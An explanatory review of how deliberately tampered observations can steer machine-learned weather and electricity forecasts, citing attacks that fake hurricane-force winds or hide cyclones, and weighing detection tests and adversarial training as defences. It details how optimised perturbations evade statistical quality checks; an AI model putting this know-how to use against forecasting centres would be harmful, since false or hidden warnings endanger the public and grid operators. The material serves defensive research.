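# Protecting machine-learned forecasts from tampered observations when detection fails

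## From measurement to forecast, and where tampering can enter

A modern weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere and projects it forward in time. For decades, forecasting centres have done this by solving the equations of the atmosphere numerically, a method called numerical weather prediction, which produces a physics-based forecast. In the past few years, machine-learned forecasters have come into use alongside it. They predict future values from patterns in past data, without solving physical equations. On many measures they are now more accurate than the physics-based systems, and they need far less computing power to run.

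Both kinds of forecast depend on measurements, so someone who deliberately alters the measurements can steer the forecast. With a machine-learned forecaster, the alteration can be so small that statistical tests miss it. Forecasting centres then have to rely on defences other than detection.

So far, such attacks are known only from experiments. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, found no such attack on a working system. They wrote under contract to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global forecasting systems. But break-ins at weather agencies do happen. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, note that in 2014 intruders compromised four websites of the US agency NOAA and briefly disrupted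 its satellite image feeds.

### From instruments to the analysis

The measurements come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and satellites. According to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*, ECMWF receives around 800 million of them a day and makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, most from some 90 satellite instruments. Satellites record radiation at many wavelengths, and software infers temperature and humidity from the pattern.

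Balloons and stations supply far fewer readings than satellites, but each reading affects the forecast more on average. The Met Office (2025), Britain's national weather service, reports that satellites supply 90 to 95% of the observations in its global system, but that conventional instruments account for about 20% of the total impact on forecasts. The share of observations an attacker controls is therefore a poor measure of how much they can change the forecast.

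Quality control comes next. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the checks in force since May 2026. Staff keep a blocklist of stations that have recently sent noisy or biased reports. For most of the remaining data, software compares each value with a short earlier forecast for the same place and time. The expected variance of the gap between them is the variance of the observation error plus that of the background error (the error of the earlier forecast). For temperature, wind and humidity, the general rule is to reject a value when the gap exceeds five times the expected standard deviation, the square root of that variance. A value with a gap below three standard deviations gets no warning flag. The limits are stricter for some instruments, such as buoys reporting wind. Later steps remove duplicates and thin out crowded data, after which about a tenth of the original data stays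 in use. Quality checks of this kind catch broken thermometers and garbled reports.

Data assimilation combines the surviving observations with the short earlier forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. The software calculates what each instrument would have measured if the earlier forecast had been exactly right, then adjusts that forecast to fit the real measurements better. A penalty discourages large adjustments, and the balance depends on the centre's confidence in each source. ECMWF's version fits observations over a window of several hours and requires the adjusted state to obey the physics of the atmosphere throughout.

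The resulting analysis is a complete grid of values, even for places without measurements. GenCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, uses a grid of about a million points with 84 values at each.

Assimilation dilutes a false reading by combining it with neighbouring observations and the earlier forecast. Some of its effect can still persist, because today's analysis shapes the short forecast that goes into tomorrow's. Because ECMWF currently starts both its physics-based and machine-learned forecasts from the same analysis, as Dance (2025) of the University of Reading points out, any error in that analysis reaches both.

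### The forecaster, the ensemble and the warning

A machine-learned forecaster uses the analysis to predict the atmosphere a few hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. GenCast uses 12-hour steps, so a 15-day forecast needs 30 of them, and any disturbance in the starting state passes through the network 30 times.

These models can be sensitive to their input even when nobody means harm. In 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, which changed the character of the analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when the existing version of AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned forecaster, was given the new analysis, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. The team had to train the next version on samples of the new analysis to remove most of the problem.

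GenCast is a diffusion model, a type better known for generating images. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained it on 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They added random noise of varying strength to real 12-hour changes in the weather, then trained a network to recover each change, given the two preceding states of the atmosphere.

To make a forecast, GenCast starts with a grid of pure noise. The network estimates what weather change could lie under the noise, given the two latest states, and the program uses that estimate to remove some of the noise. After 20 rounds, only a plausible 12-hour change remains, which the program adds to the current state. It then repeats the process with fresh noise to forecast the next 12 hours.

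The noise selects one of the many futures compatible with the present, so two runs from the same analysis drift apart. An ensemble is a set of such runs for the same forecast time, from which users can estimate probabilities. GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model without this random element, gives the same forecast every time unless someone varies its starting state.

Diffusion is one of several ways to make ensemble members differ. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) describes an ensemble of 50 members plus a control run. The program injects noise inside the network and needs only one pass per step, and the members also start from slightly different analyses. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead perturbs the network's weights and pools four separately trained models. This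 system outperforms GenCast. The randomness complicates an attack, because a useful perturbation has to work whatever noise the program draws.

At the end of the chain, national weather services combine the global forecast with local observations and issue warnings. In an example from Price and colleagues, preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, so preparation is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 5%. If an official takes the probability directly from the share of ensemble members that show a heatwave, three members out of 50 are enough. This low threshold makes a false alarm easier to cause than a missed heatwave. An attacker has to sway only three members to cause a false alarm, but to hide a real heatwave must leave no more than two that show it.

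### What counts as tampering

An adversarial observation is a measurement that someone has deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, to make a forecasting model give a wrong forecast. Ordinary instrument error is not deliberate, even when it does damage. In autumn 2025, for example, ECMWF stopped assimilating radiation data from the Arctic Weather Satellite after an unexpected shift in their bias that may well have done damage.

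Random errors point in all directions and largely cancel, whereas an attacker can make thousands of tiny errors push the forecast in the same direction. When the developers of FourCastNet, a machine-learned forecaster from 2022, added random noise to the starting fields, the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed one. Arif and colleagues instead searched for a change that would make the model's 24-hour forecast resemble conditions at 120 hours. They found one that brought the predicted temperatures closer to this false target than to the truth. This comparison somewhat overstates the attack's advantage, because averaging hides how far single runs moved and this first search put no limit on the size of the change.

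*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) also distinguishes perturbations that exploit a model's artefacts from changes that describe a different but physically plausible atmosphere. The real atmosphere is sensitive to small differences, so a good forecaster has to respond to some of them. An attacker who fakes a plausible state would mislead even a perfect model. Better training might remove the artefacts, but only better information about the real atmosphere can counter a plausible fake.

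Poisoning is a different attack that tampers with the historical data a model learns from. Mahendran and colleagues consider it impractical here because the attacker needs access to the training archive, the damage appears only in future models, and archives such as ERA5 are so well documented that changes would be easy to spot. However, ECMWF also trains AIFS on recent operational analyses, so an observation falsified today could in principle end up in the training data.

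Someone could also alter the finished forecast on its way to the user, without touching the model. Protecting that output is a matter of ordinary computer security, but one system's forecast is often another's input, as the electricity example below shows.

### The attacker's goal, access and knowledge

Experiments in this field differ mainly in what they let the attacker want, reach and know.

An attacker may want to invent an event, hide one, or bias a quantity such as next week's wind over a region full of turbines. Commodity traders and insurers could profit from such a bias without a false storm. Researchers write the goal as a number for the search to push up or down. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) made GenCast predict extreme weather that was not coming. Their example for London is to make the lowest wind speed predicted anywhere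 in a box around the city as high as possible. *FABLE* (2025) adds that a careful attacker wants the forecast to change only at the chosen places and times, and the altered input to keep its natural correlations in space and time.

Access means which data the attacker can change, and by how much. Imgrund and colleagues assume the attacker controls one polar-orbiting satellite out of roughly a hundred meteorological satellites that feed the analysis. The attacker might tamper with transmissions, break into a ground station, or be the state that operates the satellite. From this assumption, the researchers derive a noise budget that limits the perturbation to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error.

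Imgrund and colleagues, however, perturbed the finished analysis rather than the satellite's readings. A real attacker would have to get the same pattern through quality control, thinning and assimilation, which blends every reading with its neighbours. The experiment does not show whether tampering with one satellite could produce that pattern. The attacker would also have to act before the analysis exists and keep tampering through successive forecasts until somebody made a decision. The researchers reply that their budget is conservative, and that future systems will forecast directly from observations, which would let an attacker optimise the readings themselves. ECMWF is already experimenting with such a system.

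An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's weights, to black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. With the weights, an attacker can compute how the forecast responds to each input value and shift all the values in the harmful direction at once. White-box access is realistic for weather, since ECMWF and others publish their models. Without the weights, the attacker must learn by trial, and can make few trials if the forecaster runs every 12 hours. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this kind of attack, would take 500 days. The attacker can instead build an imitation of the model and attack that, hoping that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on the original.

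### The same problem in electricity

Grid operators forecast tomorrow's demand partly from tomorrow's predicted temperature. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports an attack on a neural network that does this. The attack changed the temperatures by at most 1°F, and the temperature curve still looked normal. But the demand forecast moved by more than 500 megawatts at some hours, upwards in the first half of the 300-hour test and downwards in the second, as the attacker intended.

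Here the attacker can alter a single weather input and aims to bias the load forecast. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) explains that when the forecast is too low, the operator schedules too few generators. Reserves can cover a modest shortfall at extra cost, but a large one forces the operator to cut customers off.

Attackers can also learn about the model more easily than in weather forecasting. Utilities increasingly run these models on cloud platforms, and *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) assumes an attacker who can query the model there without knowing its internals.

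In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues found that their forecasting network for individual wind farms was fairly robust against all the attacks they tried. Researchers have run similar attacks on forecasts of solar output and grid inertia, and *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) identifies electricity prices as the neglected case.

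### Judging a defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it must overcome. This is the test that matters for a defence, because an attacker can usually account for the defence when searching for effective alterations. For instance, ECMWF publishes its rejection limits, so anyone can restrict the search to altered values within those limits.

When Arif and colleagues confined their perturbation to one region, it appeared on the map as a visible patch that a meteorologist might well have noticed. Adding penalties for abrupt transitions and for values outside a set range was enough to produce a diffuse pattern that blended into the field. A defender who had tested a visual check against only the original version would have thought the check worked. Similarly, a hardened model may resist every perturbation designed for its predecessor and still fail against one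 designed for the hardened version. Even surviving an adaptive attack does not prove that a model is safe, because a better search may still find a perturbation that works.

The defences act at different points along the chain from measurement to forecast. Developers can train a model on inputs perturbed to degrade its output as much as possible (adversarial training), or average its output over many randomly perturbed copies of the input (randomised smoothing). Forecasters can compare several machine-learned models with one another or check them against a physics-based forecast. Before the data reach the model, centres can combine redundant observations to limit the influence of any one source. They can also restrict who supplies data and who can study the model.

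## Why statistical tests miss optimised tampering

Crude tampering tends to stand out. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) mentions a French investigation into temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport, which followed unusual spikes that coincided with profitable bets on the weather. Quality control is good at catching spikes, but an attacker can shift a forecast without them by making many tiny changes that all push it the same way.

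The most detailed evidence comes from Imgrund and colleagues, who attacked GenCast and estimated how often an ideal statistical test would catch the attack.

### The attack on GenCast

The researchers used weather data from 2022 and a version of GenCast with a one-degree grid, which has 65,160 points and more than five million values. They drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, among them Suez, Leipzig and Los Angeles, and gave each a random date. For each place, they tried to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature or rainfall by altering both atmospheric states in the model's input two days earlier. They measured the result by the median of five ensemble members, so a single outlier could not make an attack look successful.

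The search for a perturbation resembles training, in which a program adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, except that here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the input. At each step it shifts the input values in the direction that helps the attacker, then scales the changes to fit the noise budget. The changes to each variable must also average zero, so the attack cannot raise temperatures everywhere.

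Calculating which way to change the observations takes too much computing if it has to go through every round of a diffusion model's noise removal. Imgrund and colleagues therefore used a shortened version of the process that still includes both strong and weak noise. When they replaced it with the cruder shortcut used in GenCast's own training, the attack achieved only 59% of the original deviation for wind and 34% for rain.

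To set the threshold for a false extreme, the researchers took the largest departure from normal at each location in each year of the historical record. They calculated the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima and averaged it over the globe. On average, the attack needed a noise level of about 0.08% to pass this threshold for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the full budget of 0.25%, it raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6°C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 millimetres. The added wind alone is comparable to that of a Category 1 hurricane. The percentages measure the amount of noise, not the share of values altered, and the attack can make small changes to values all over the grid.

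Places near the equator needed somewhat less noise than places far from it, but even at the most resistant latitudes, the average amount needed was below the full budget.

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events, using the full budget two and a half days before each one peaked. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast showed no rain at all in the target region. The intermediate steps looked plausible, with the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans to a place the researchers had chosen.

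The attack also removed the European heatwave of July 2006 from the forecast, but less convincingly. Predicted temperatures around the North Sea fell to 5–10°C, which a forecaster would probably have questioned. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one. Because the three cases were hand-picked, they show that hiding an event is possible but not how often it would succeed.

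### A test for extra variance

Imgrund and colleagues treat the natural error in every analysis as Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, and the attack as a little more noise on top. The variances of independent noises add, so if the natural error has variance σ² and the attack adds noise with variance ε², the total is σ² + ε². A defender who knows σ² can look for the excess.

The chi-square test for variance divides each error by σ, squares the result and adds up the squares. Without an attack, the sum should be close to the number of values. The test raises an alarm if the sum is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

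The researchers gave the defender several advantages. They assumed that the natural variance never changes and that the defender knows it exactly. They left out observation error, which would have helped conceal the attack. The test also needs the errors themselves, which a real defender could obtain only by knowing the true state of the atmosphere.

For each target, Imgrund and colleagues estimated the least noise that would produce a false extreme and the probability that the test would detect that much noise. They did the same for two older attacks on diffusion models. AdvDM was built to stop image generators from imitating artists, and DP-Attacker was built to disrupt robot control.

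| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The test catches the older attacks because they need more noise to reach the same goal, usually more than the full budget allows. The test measures only the total amount of noise, so a more efficient attack is harder to detect.

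### How far the detection rates depend on the assumptions

Neither the paper by Imgrund and colleagues nor their presentation slides state how many values the test used or how often it would raise a false alarm. The following calculation is not theirs, but it shows how much these choices matter.

Suppose the test uses N independent values, and the attack raises the standard deviation of the total error by a fraction r. Without an attack, the sum of squares averages N, with a standard deviation of √(2N). The attack raises the average by about 2rN. In units of that standard deviation, the shift is therefore

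2rN / √(2N) = r√(2N).

If the defender accepts false alarms in 0.1% of tests, the threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations above the test statistic's average. Tampering that shifts the statistic by that much triggers the alarm half the time, and a shift of one standard deviation rarely does.

With five million values, √(2N) is about 3,160. The size of r depends on what a noise level of 0.08% means. The paper defines ε as the standard deviation of the added noise. If that is 0.08% of the natural standard deviation, the total variance rises by less than one part in a million, which no test of this kind could detect. But the paper's graphs show the budget as an "increase in noise", which could instead mean that the total variance or the total standard deviation rises by 0.08%. The table gives the detection rate for each meaning at three false-alarm rates.

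| What 0.08% refers to | Shift | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the added noise, relative to the natural error | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Rise in total variance | 1.3 | 3% | 14% | 35% |
| Rise in total standard deviation | 2.5 | 29% | 58% | 81% |

A rise in total variance, combined with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, gives a rate close to the published rates of about 3%. The match can only be approximate because different targets need different amounts of noise.

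Other published figures support this. Extra noise can only make an alarm more likely, so the 0.20% detection rate for rainfall means the false-alarm rate was at most 0.20%. DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold within the 0.25% budget, but the test detected it 46% of the time. If the budget limited the standard deviation of the added noise, the detection rate would have been barely higher than the false-alarm rate.

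DP-Attacker's wind results help to show whether the budget refers to variance or standard deviation, the two remaining meanings. The attack could not reach the wind threshold within the budget, and its detection rate there was 95%. With five million values, that rate corresponds to a 0.30% rise in variance, which exceeds the budget and is consistent with that failure. The equivalent rise in standard deviation is 0.15%, which is within the budget. The standard deviation reading would still fit if the test had used a quarter as many values, so the figures support the variance reading but do not prove it.

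If that reading is right, the added noise at the full budget would have a standard deviation of 5% of the natural one (√0.0025), rather than the 0.25% that the paper's wording suggests. That is still small, but it is 20 times as large.

The published detection rates also apply only to the smallest perturbation that produces a false extreme. They do not cover the most dramatic results, the hurricane-force winds and the hidden events, which required the full budget. With the full budget, the shift would be about 4, and the ideal test would raise the alarm roughly 80% of the time.

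A real test would do much worse than the ideal one. The defender would have to know the natural variance to better than 0.08%, since an error of that size in σ² shifts the test result as much as the attack does. Natural error varies with the season and the weather, and routine changes such as ECMWF's 2026 upgrade also alter the analysis. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated too, so five million values contain much less information than five million independent ones would. If they were equivalent to only 50,000 independent values, the 3% detection rate would fall to about 0.15%.

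A defender could catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. But with a test every 12 hours, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every ten days, and the ideal test would still miss about two thirds of the attacks.

Pooling evidence over time could help the defender more, because an attacker usually has to keep tampering through several forecasts. Pooling ten successive analyses would raise the ideal detection rate from 3% to about 80% if the analyses' errors were independent. However, Imgrund and colleagues point out that the attacker could also spread smaller changes over a longer period.

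### Looking for structure

If the extra noise is Gaussian and independent, no test with the same false-alarm rate can detect it more often than the chi-square test. Mahendran and colleagues recommend monitoring the input with other tools, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of values with an earlier one, but that test would detect this kind of noise even less often.

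Unlike random noise, an optimised perturbation has a specific pattern, but the chi-square test ignores where the errors lie and how they relate to one another. A defender who knew the exact pattern could look for it directly. Under the same ideal assumptions as before, the shift would then be √N times the ratio of the added standard deviation to the natural one. For a 0.08% rise in variance that comes to about 63, compared with 1.3 for the chi-square test, and the attack could not escape detection. No defender has that knowledge, but the gap is so large that a test using even part of it could be much more sensitive than the chi-square test.

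One way to look for structure in a perturbation is to check it against the laws of physics. Temperature, pressure and wind depend on one another, but Imgrund and colleagues did not require their perturbation to respect these relations. In one experiment, Arif and colleagues attacked FourCastNet by changing the temperature near the ground but not the related wind and pressure fields. A check that compares variables with one another might detect this mismatch. Mahendran and colleagues suggest comparing the whole input with previous states, and individual weather stations with the conditions around them. They argue that such monitoring limits what an attacker can do even if it misses some attacks. None of these researchers measured how many attacks a physical check would catch.

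A check that observations obey physical relations needs some tolerance, because measurement errors mean that even untampered data do not obey them exactly. An attacker can search for perturbations within that tolerance. Imgrund and colleagues warn that extreme weather is anomalous by definition. A check strict enough to reject a fabricated storm may therefore reject a real one, when an accurate forecast matters most.

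Physical flaws can also appear in the forecast itself. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked a quarter-degree version of GraphCast. They could control the tracks of tropical cyclones, but the resulting forecasts had unrealistic temperature and wind gradients. It is unclear how useful this flaw is as a sign of tampering, because such models tend to blur fine detail even without an attack, and the attack only made the blurring worse. Froelich and Engelke are already working on removing the flaw because they want to generate realistic synthetic storms for scientific study.

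The other approach is to let a program learn what normal input looks like. *FABLE* tests three such anomaly detectors on attacks against FourCastNet. The researchers split each input into coarse and fine patterns in space and time, then gave the detectors statistics on each part. The attack makes most of its changes in the fine patterns, which preserves the large-scale structure of the weather.

A detector based on principal component analysis, which learns the main ways normal data vary, caught every input altered with random noise but only 7% of those altered by *FABLE*'s method. Local Outlier Factor, which looks for inputs unlike their nearest neighbours, caught 53%. Isolation Forest, which looks for inputs that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 95%.

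The last figure looks good only if one ignores false alarms. Only 65% of Isolation Forest's alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the detector must have flagged about half of the clean ones. At that rate, a forecasting centre that ran it twice a day would get about one false alarm a day, and almost all of its alarms would be false because real attacks are rare.

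Stealth also makes an attack less precise. On FourCastNet, *FABLE*'s method missed its target by nearly five times as much as the most accurate rival attack, although it still came about 12 times closer than random noise. A detector that misses many attacks can therefore still make them less precise.

### Attacks on other forecasters

Researchers have steered several different types of forecasting model with optimised perturbations, so the weakness is not limited to diffusion models. But most of these studies allowed much larger changes than Imgrund and colleagues did, so they provide less evidence about tampering that stays within the range of natural error.

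*FABLE*'s method worked on FourCastNet and on CLCRN, a smaller model that forecasts a single weather variable on a regional grid. For temperature, *FABLE* tried to move the forecast at chosen places by 9 to 10 degrees. It allowed any single input value to change by up to 2.5 standard deviations of the weather itself, although the average change was far smaller. It also adapted FourCastNet to forecast one variable at a time on a very coarse grid of 2,048 points, making it far simpler than an operational system.

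Arif and colleagues' attack on temperature in FourCastNet was about 2.5 times as strong as random noise within the temperature field, although they describe their perturbations as smaller than random noise. They compared the overall size of each perturbation with that of the noise that FourCastNet's developers had added to all 20 weather variables. The temperature attack was 0.565 times that size, but all of it was in one variable, which gives the figure of 2.5 (0.565 × √20). They judged the attack's stealth by its smoothness and overall size, and did not run a detection test. When they confined the attack to South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the intended temperatures, possibly because the model mixes neighbouring regions as it steps forward.

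Deng and colleagues targeted the predicted track of a tropical cyclone, which is closer to what the public sees. They used GraphCast for the forecast and a separate program, TempestExtremes, to find the cyclones in it. TempestExtremes applies fixed rules, such as looking for low pressure with a warm core, and an attacker cannot directly calculate how its output responds to small changes in its input. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes and attacked that network.

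Altering GraphCast's finished forecast produced 56% of the intended cyclone tracks in three-day forecasts, and 75% in nine-and-a-half-day forecasts for ten major storms. The best older method produced 32% and 22%, respectively. About 5% and 8% of the tracks in the altered forecasts were false alarms that matched no intended track. These stray cyclones would make a forecaster suspicious.

These figures describe tampering done after the model has run. Altering the input is harder, because changes to two time steps have to steer the forecast for days. Deng and colleagues first worked out what altered forecast would produce the desired track, then searched for an input that leads to it, letting input values move by up to three standard deviations.

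Not every forecasting model is so easy to manipulate. The wind-farm network that Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues attacked was fairly robust even without special protection. How much an attacker can change a model's forecasts depends on what it forecasts and how it was built, and developers can influence the latter through training.

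## Adversarial training of forecasting models

Adversarial training can make a forecasting model more resistant to tampered data. During training, a program alters each example to make the current model's forecast as bad as possible, and the model learns to forecast correctly from the altered data. Researchers developed the method for image recognition and have since tried it on electricity use, road traffic, wind power and single-site weather records. Its effect on error under attack has ranged from a nearly sixfold reduction to a slight increase. Nobody appears to have published a global weather model trained this way.

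### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L measures how far the forecast f for an input x lies from the true outcome y. Adversarial training puts a second search inside the first:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, S is the set of perturbations that the noise budget allows, and E is the average over the training data. The inner search finds the perturbation in S that makes the loss as large as possible, as an attacker would. The outer search is ordinary training on the perturbed data. Researchers call this a min-max objective.

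*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* studies two models, one of which estimates Germany's total wind power output from maps of predicted wind speed, using a network designed for images. The attacks can change each predicted wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second.

The program starts from the true maps, makes a forecast and works out, for every wind speed, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. It moves each value by about 0.01 metres per second in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats from the altered maps. After 100 rounds it passes the altered maps to the training procedure, which adjusts the weights to bring the forecast closer to the true output. When the same example comes up again, the program searches again, because the old perturbation was fitted to the earlier weights.

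A linear model shows why adversarial training differs from training on random noise. Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of n inputs, and each input can change by at most ε. The worst perturbation moves every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight w, which shifts the forecast by ε Σ|w|. Random changes of the same size largely cancel and typically shift it by only ε √(Σw²). If the weights are of similar size, the first shift is about √n times the second. The German model uses 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts, so the factor would be about 200 for a linear model with that many inputs.

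In a linear model, adversarial training in effect penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, Σ|w|. This penalty shrinks large weights of opposite sign, whose effects cancel out in ordinary weather but which an attacker can exploit. Neural networks also often behave roughly linearly when perturbations are small.

### Choosing what the model should resist

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but a forecast is a series of numbers, so the developer has to decide which errors count as harm. The wind power researchers distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the forecast as wrong as possible, from targeted attacks, which make it follow a particular curve. A semi-targeted attack pushes the forecast into a chosen range, such as between half and three quarters of capacity. The inner search in the formula above is untargeted, so it prepares the model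 mainly for perturbations that raise its total error.

Average error across a global weather forecast is a poor measure of what an attacker wants. A false hurricane at one city may change only one of the 65,160 wind values on a one-degree grid, which hardly affects the average. An inner search that maximised the average would look for moderate errors over large areas. A developer could instead pick a region and a weather variable at random for each training example and maximise the error there, so that the model is trained against false storms in many places.

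The time of the false event matters too, because a small error after 12 hours can become a large one after two days. Training against attacks on the first step alone takes little compute, but it doesn't account for this growth. To account for it, the program has to trace the effect of every input value through every forecast step.

When a model predicts a probability distribution, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The attack then has to work across many random draws from the model, so the program averages over several draws when it searches for the harmful direction. With this loss, the model can improve its score under attack by predicting a wider range, even if the attack still moves the centre of the forecast. A vague forecast may be less dangerous than a confident false one, but users lose information either way.

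The perturbation budget determines how large a change in its inputs the model learns to ignore. An attacker can exceed a budget that is too small, while one that is too large trains the model to disregard real differences in the weather. The wind power researchers based their budget on the power curve of a common German turbine, the Enercon E-115. On that curve, a change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never alter the output by more than 10% of capacity, so a larger response points to a fault in the model.

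The wind power budget limits the change to each value, while Imgrund and colleagues limit the standard deviation of the changes over the whole grid. Their limit would let an attacker alter a single grid point by about 255 times the permitted standard deviation (√65,160) if all other points were left unchanged. A model trained only on small changes at every point would have had no training examples of such a spike.

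### Attacks through related series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports the main early experiment on probabilistic forecasts. The attacker leaves the target series unchanged and alters other input series. For example, to distort the forecast for one electricity customer, the attacker changes the past consumption recorded for other customers.

The forecaster was DeepVAR, a recurrent network that predicted a joint distribution for ten series. For traffic and electricity, it used four days of hourly data to predict the next day. The traffic data measure lane occupancy in San Francisco, and the electricity data measure individual customers' consumption. The attacker tried to halve or double the forecast, and the researchers reported whichever attempt did more damage.

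The attacker could change any past value by up to half of the largest value in the input, and stealth depended mostly on altering few series. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about perturbations small enough to pass as measurement error.

Liu and colleagues built two versions of the attack. The deterministic version first searches for changes to all the series, then keeps the changes to the most altered series and restores the rest. The probabilistic version trains a generator of perturbations. For each series, the generator learns the probability of altering it and a bell-shaped distribution from which to draw the changes. A constraint on the probabilities limits the expected number of altered series. The altered series vary from one draw to the next, which makes the attack harder to spot.

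A developer can also use the generator for defence by training it together with the forecaster. Liu and colleagues trained the two in turns, starting with the generator and holding one fixed while the other learned. The generator learned to drive the forecaster's predictions away from the truth, and the forecaster learned to give the truth a higher probability despite the perturbed input. They set the generator to alter five series on average and trained it without information about which series the eventual attacker would target.

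The table shows some of the results. The loss compares nine quantiles of the forecast with the true outcome, and lower is better.

| Data and attack | Series the attacker may alter | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | – | 0.2283 | 0.1837 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 3 | 0.2150 | 0.1687 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 9 | 0.4635 | 0.1970 |
| Electricity, no attack | – | 0.2909 | 0.2342 |
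| Electricity, probabilistic | 1 | 0.4364 | 0.4935 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 3 | 0.7245 | 0.8079 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 5 | 0.9143 | 0.5265 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 9 | 1.0317 | 0.6466 |

On the traffic data, the defence reduced the loss from 0.4635 to 0.1970 when the limit was nine series, which in practice meant all eight non-target series. The reduced loss was lower than the ordinary model's loss without an attack.

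On the electricity data, adversarial training increased the loss when the probabilistic attack could alter only one or three series. With three, the loss rose from 0.7245 to 0.8079, possibly because the model was trained against perturbations of about five series. But the researchers used the same setting on the traffic data, where the defence helped at every limit on the number of altered series. The increase may also be partly due to chance, since the reported spreads of the two losses, 0.24 and 0.28, are about three times the difference between them. With five series, adversarial training reduced the loss by 0.39, a much larger change.

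Clean accuracy improved on both data sets and on a third, of New York taxi rides. On a fourth, of visits to Wikipedia pages, the clean loss rose by about 40%, from 0.1645 to 0.2331.

The improvements in clean accuracy are weaker evidence than they look. Training on random noise improved the clean loss about as much on electricity and even more on traffic, to 0.1573. The original models had probably overfitted their training data, in which case almost any disturbance would have helped. The loss also covers only the values that the attacker targeted, so the experiment does not show what happened to the rest of the forecast. The targeted values were one customer in the last hour of the forecast for electricity, and two lanes in the last two hours for traffic.

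Adversarial training seems to have sometimes widened the model's predicted range without improving its average forecast. When the deterministic attack could alter nine electricity series, adversarial training reduced the quantile loss from 0.8282 to 0.7503, but the relative error of the average forecast rose from 101% to 125%. The two measures would be equal for a forecast with no spread, so the model probably predicted a wider range around a less accurate centre. The average forecast was worse than the undefended model's whenever the deterministic attack could alter three or more series. When the probabilistic attack could alter five or seven series, adversarial training improved both measures.

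### Wind power and single-site weather

The wind power study shows more clearly how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because it measured the error over whole forecasts. Its second model predicts the output of individual wind farms eight hours ahead. The errors below are percentages of installed capacity.

| Model | Training | No attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary | 5.24 | 46.18 |
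| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22 | 7.77 |
| Single farms | Ordinary | 12.90 | 15.30 |
| Single farms | Adversarial | 13.24 | 14.99 |

Without adversarial training, the German model's error rose by 41 percentage points under attack, although the attack's changes to wind speed should not move the output by more than 10. Adversarial training removed most of this unphysical response but raised the error on untampered data by almost a fifth. It also made the model more resistant to semi-targeted attacks, which try to steer the forecast into a chosen range. On a scale from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), the model's score against these attacks rose from 0.10 or less to between 0.46 and 0.67.

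Adversarial training barely helped the wind-farm model. It reduced the model's error under attack by 0.31 points but raised its error on clean data by 0.34. The attack could do little damage even without it, because the attacker could make only a small change to one wind speed for each of the eight hours.

In one example, the researchers tried to make a wind-farm power forecast follow a chosen curve. The forecast came close only when they let wind speeds change by up to about 10 metres per second, and the altered wind speeds then often resembled the chosen curve. The model was responding correctly to false weather data, and training should not change that response.

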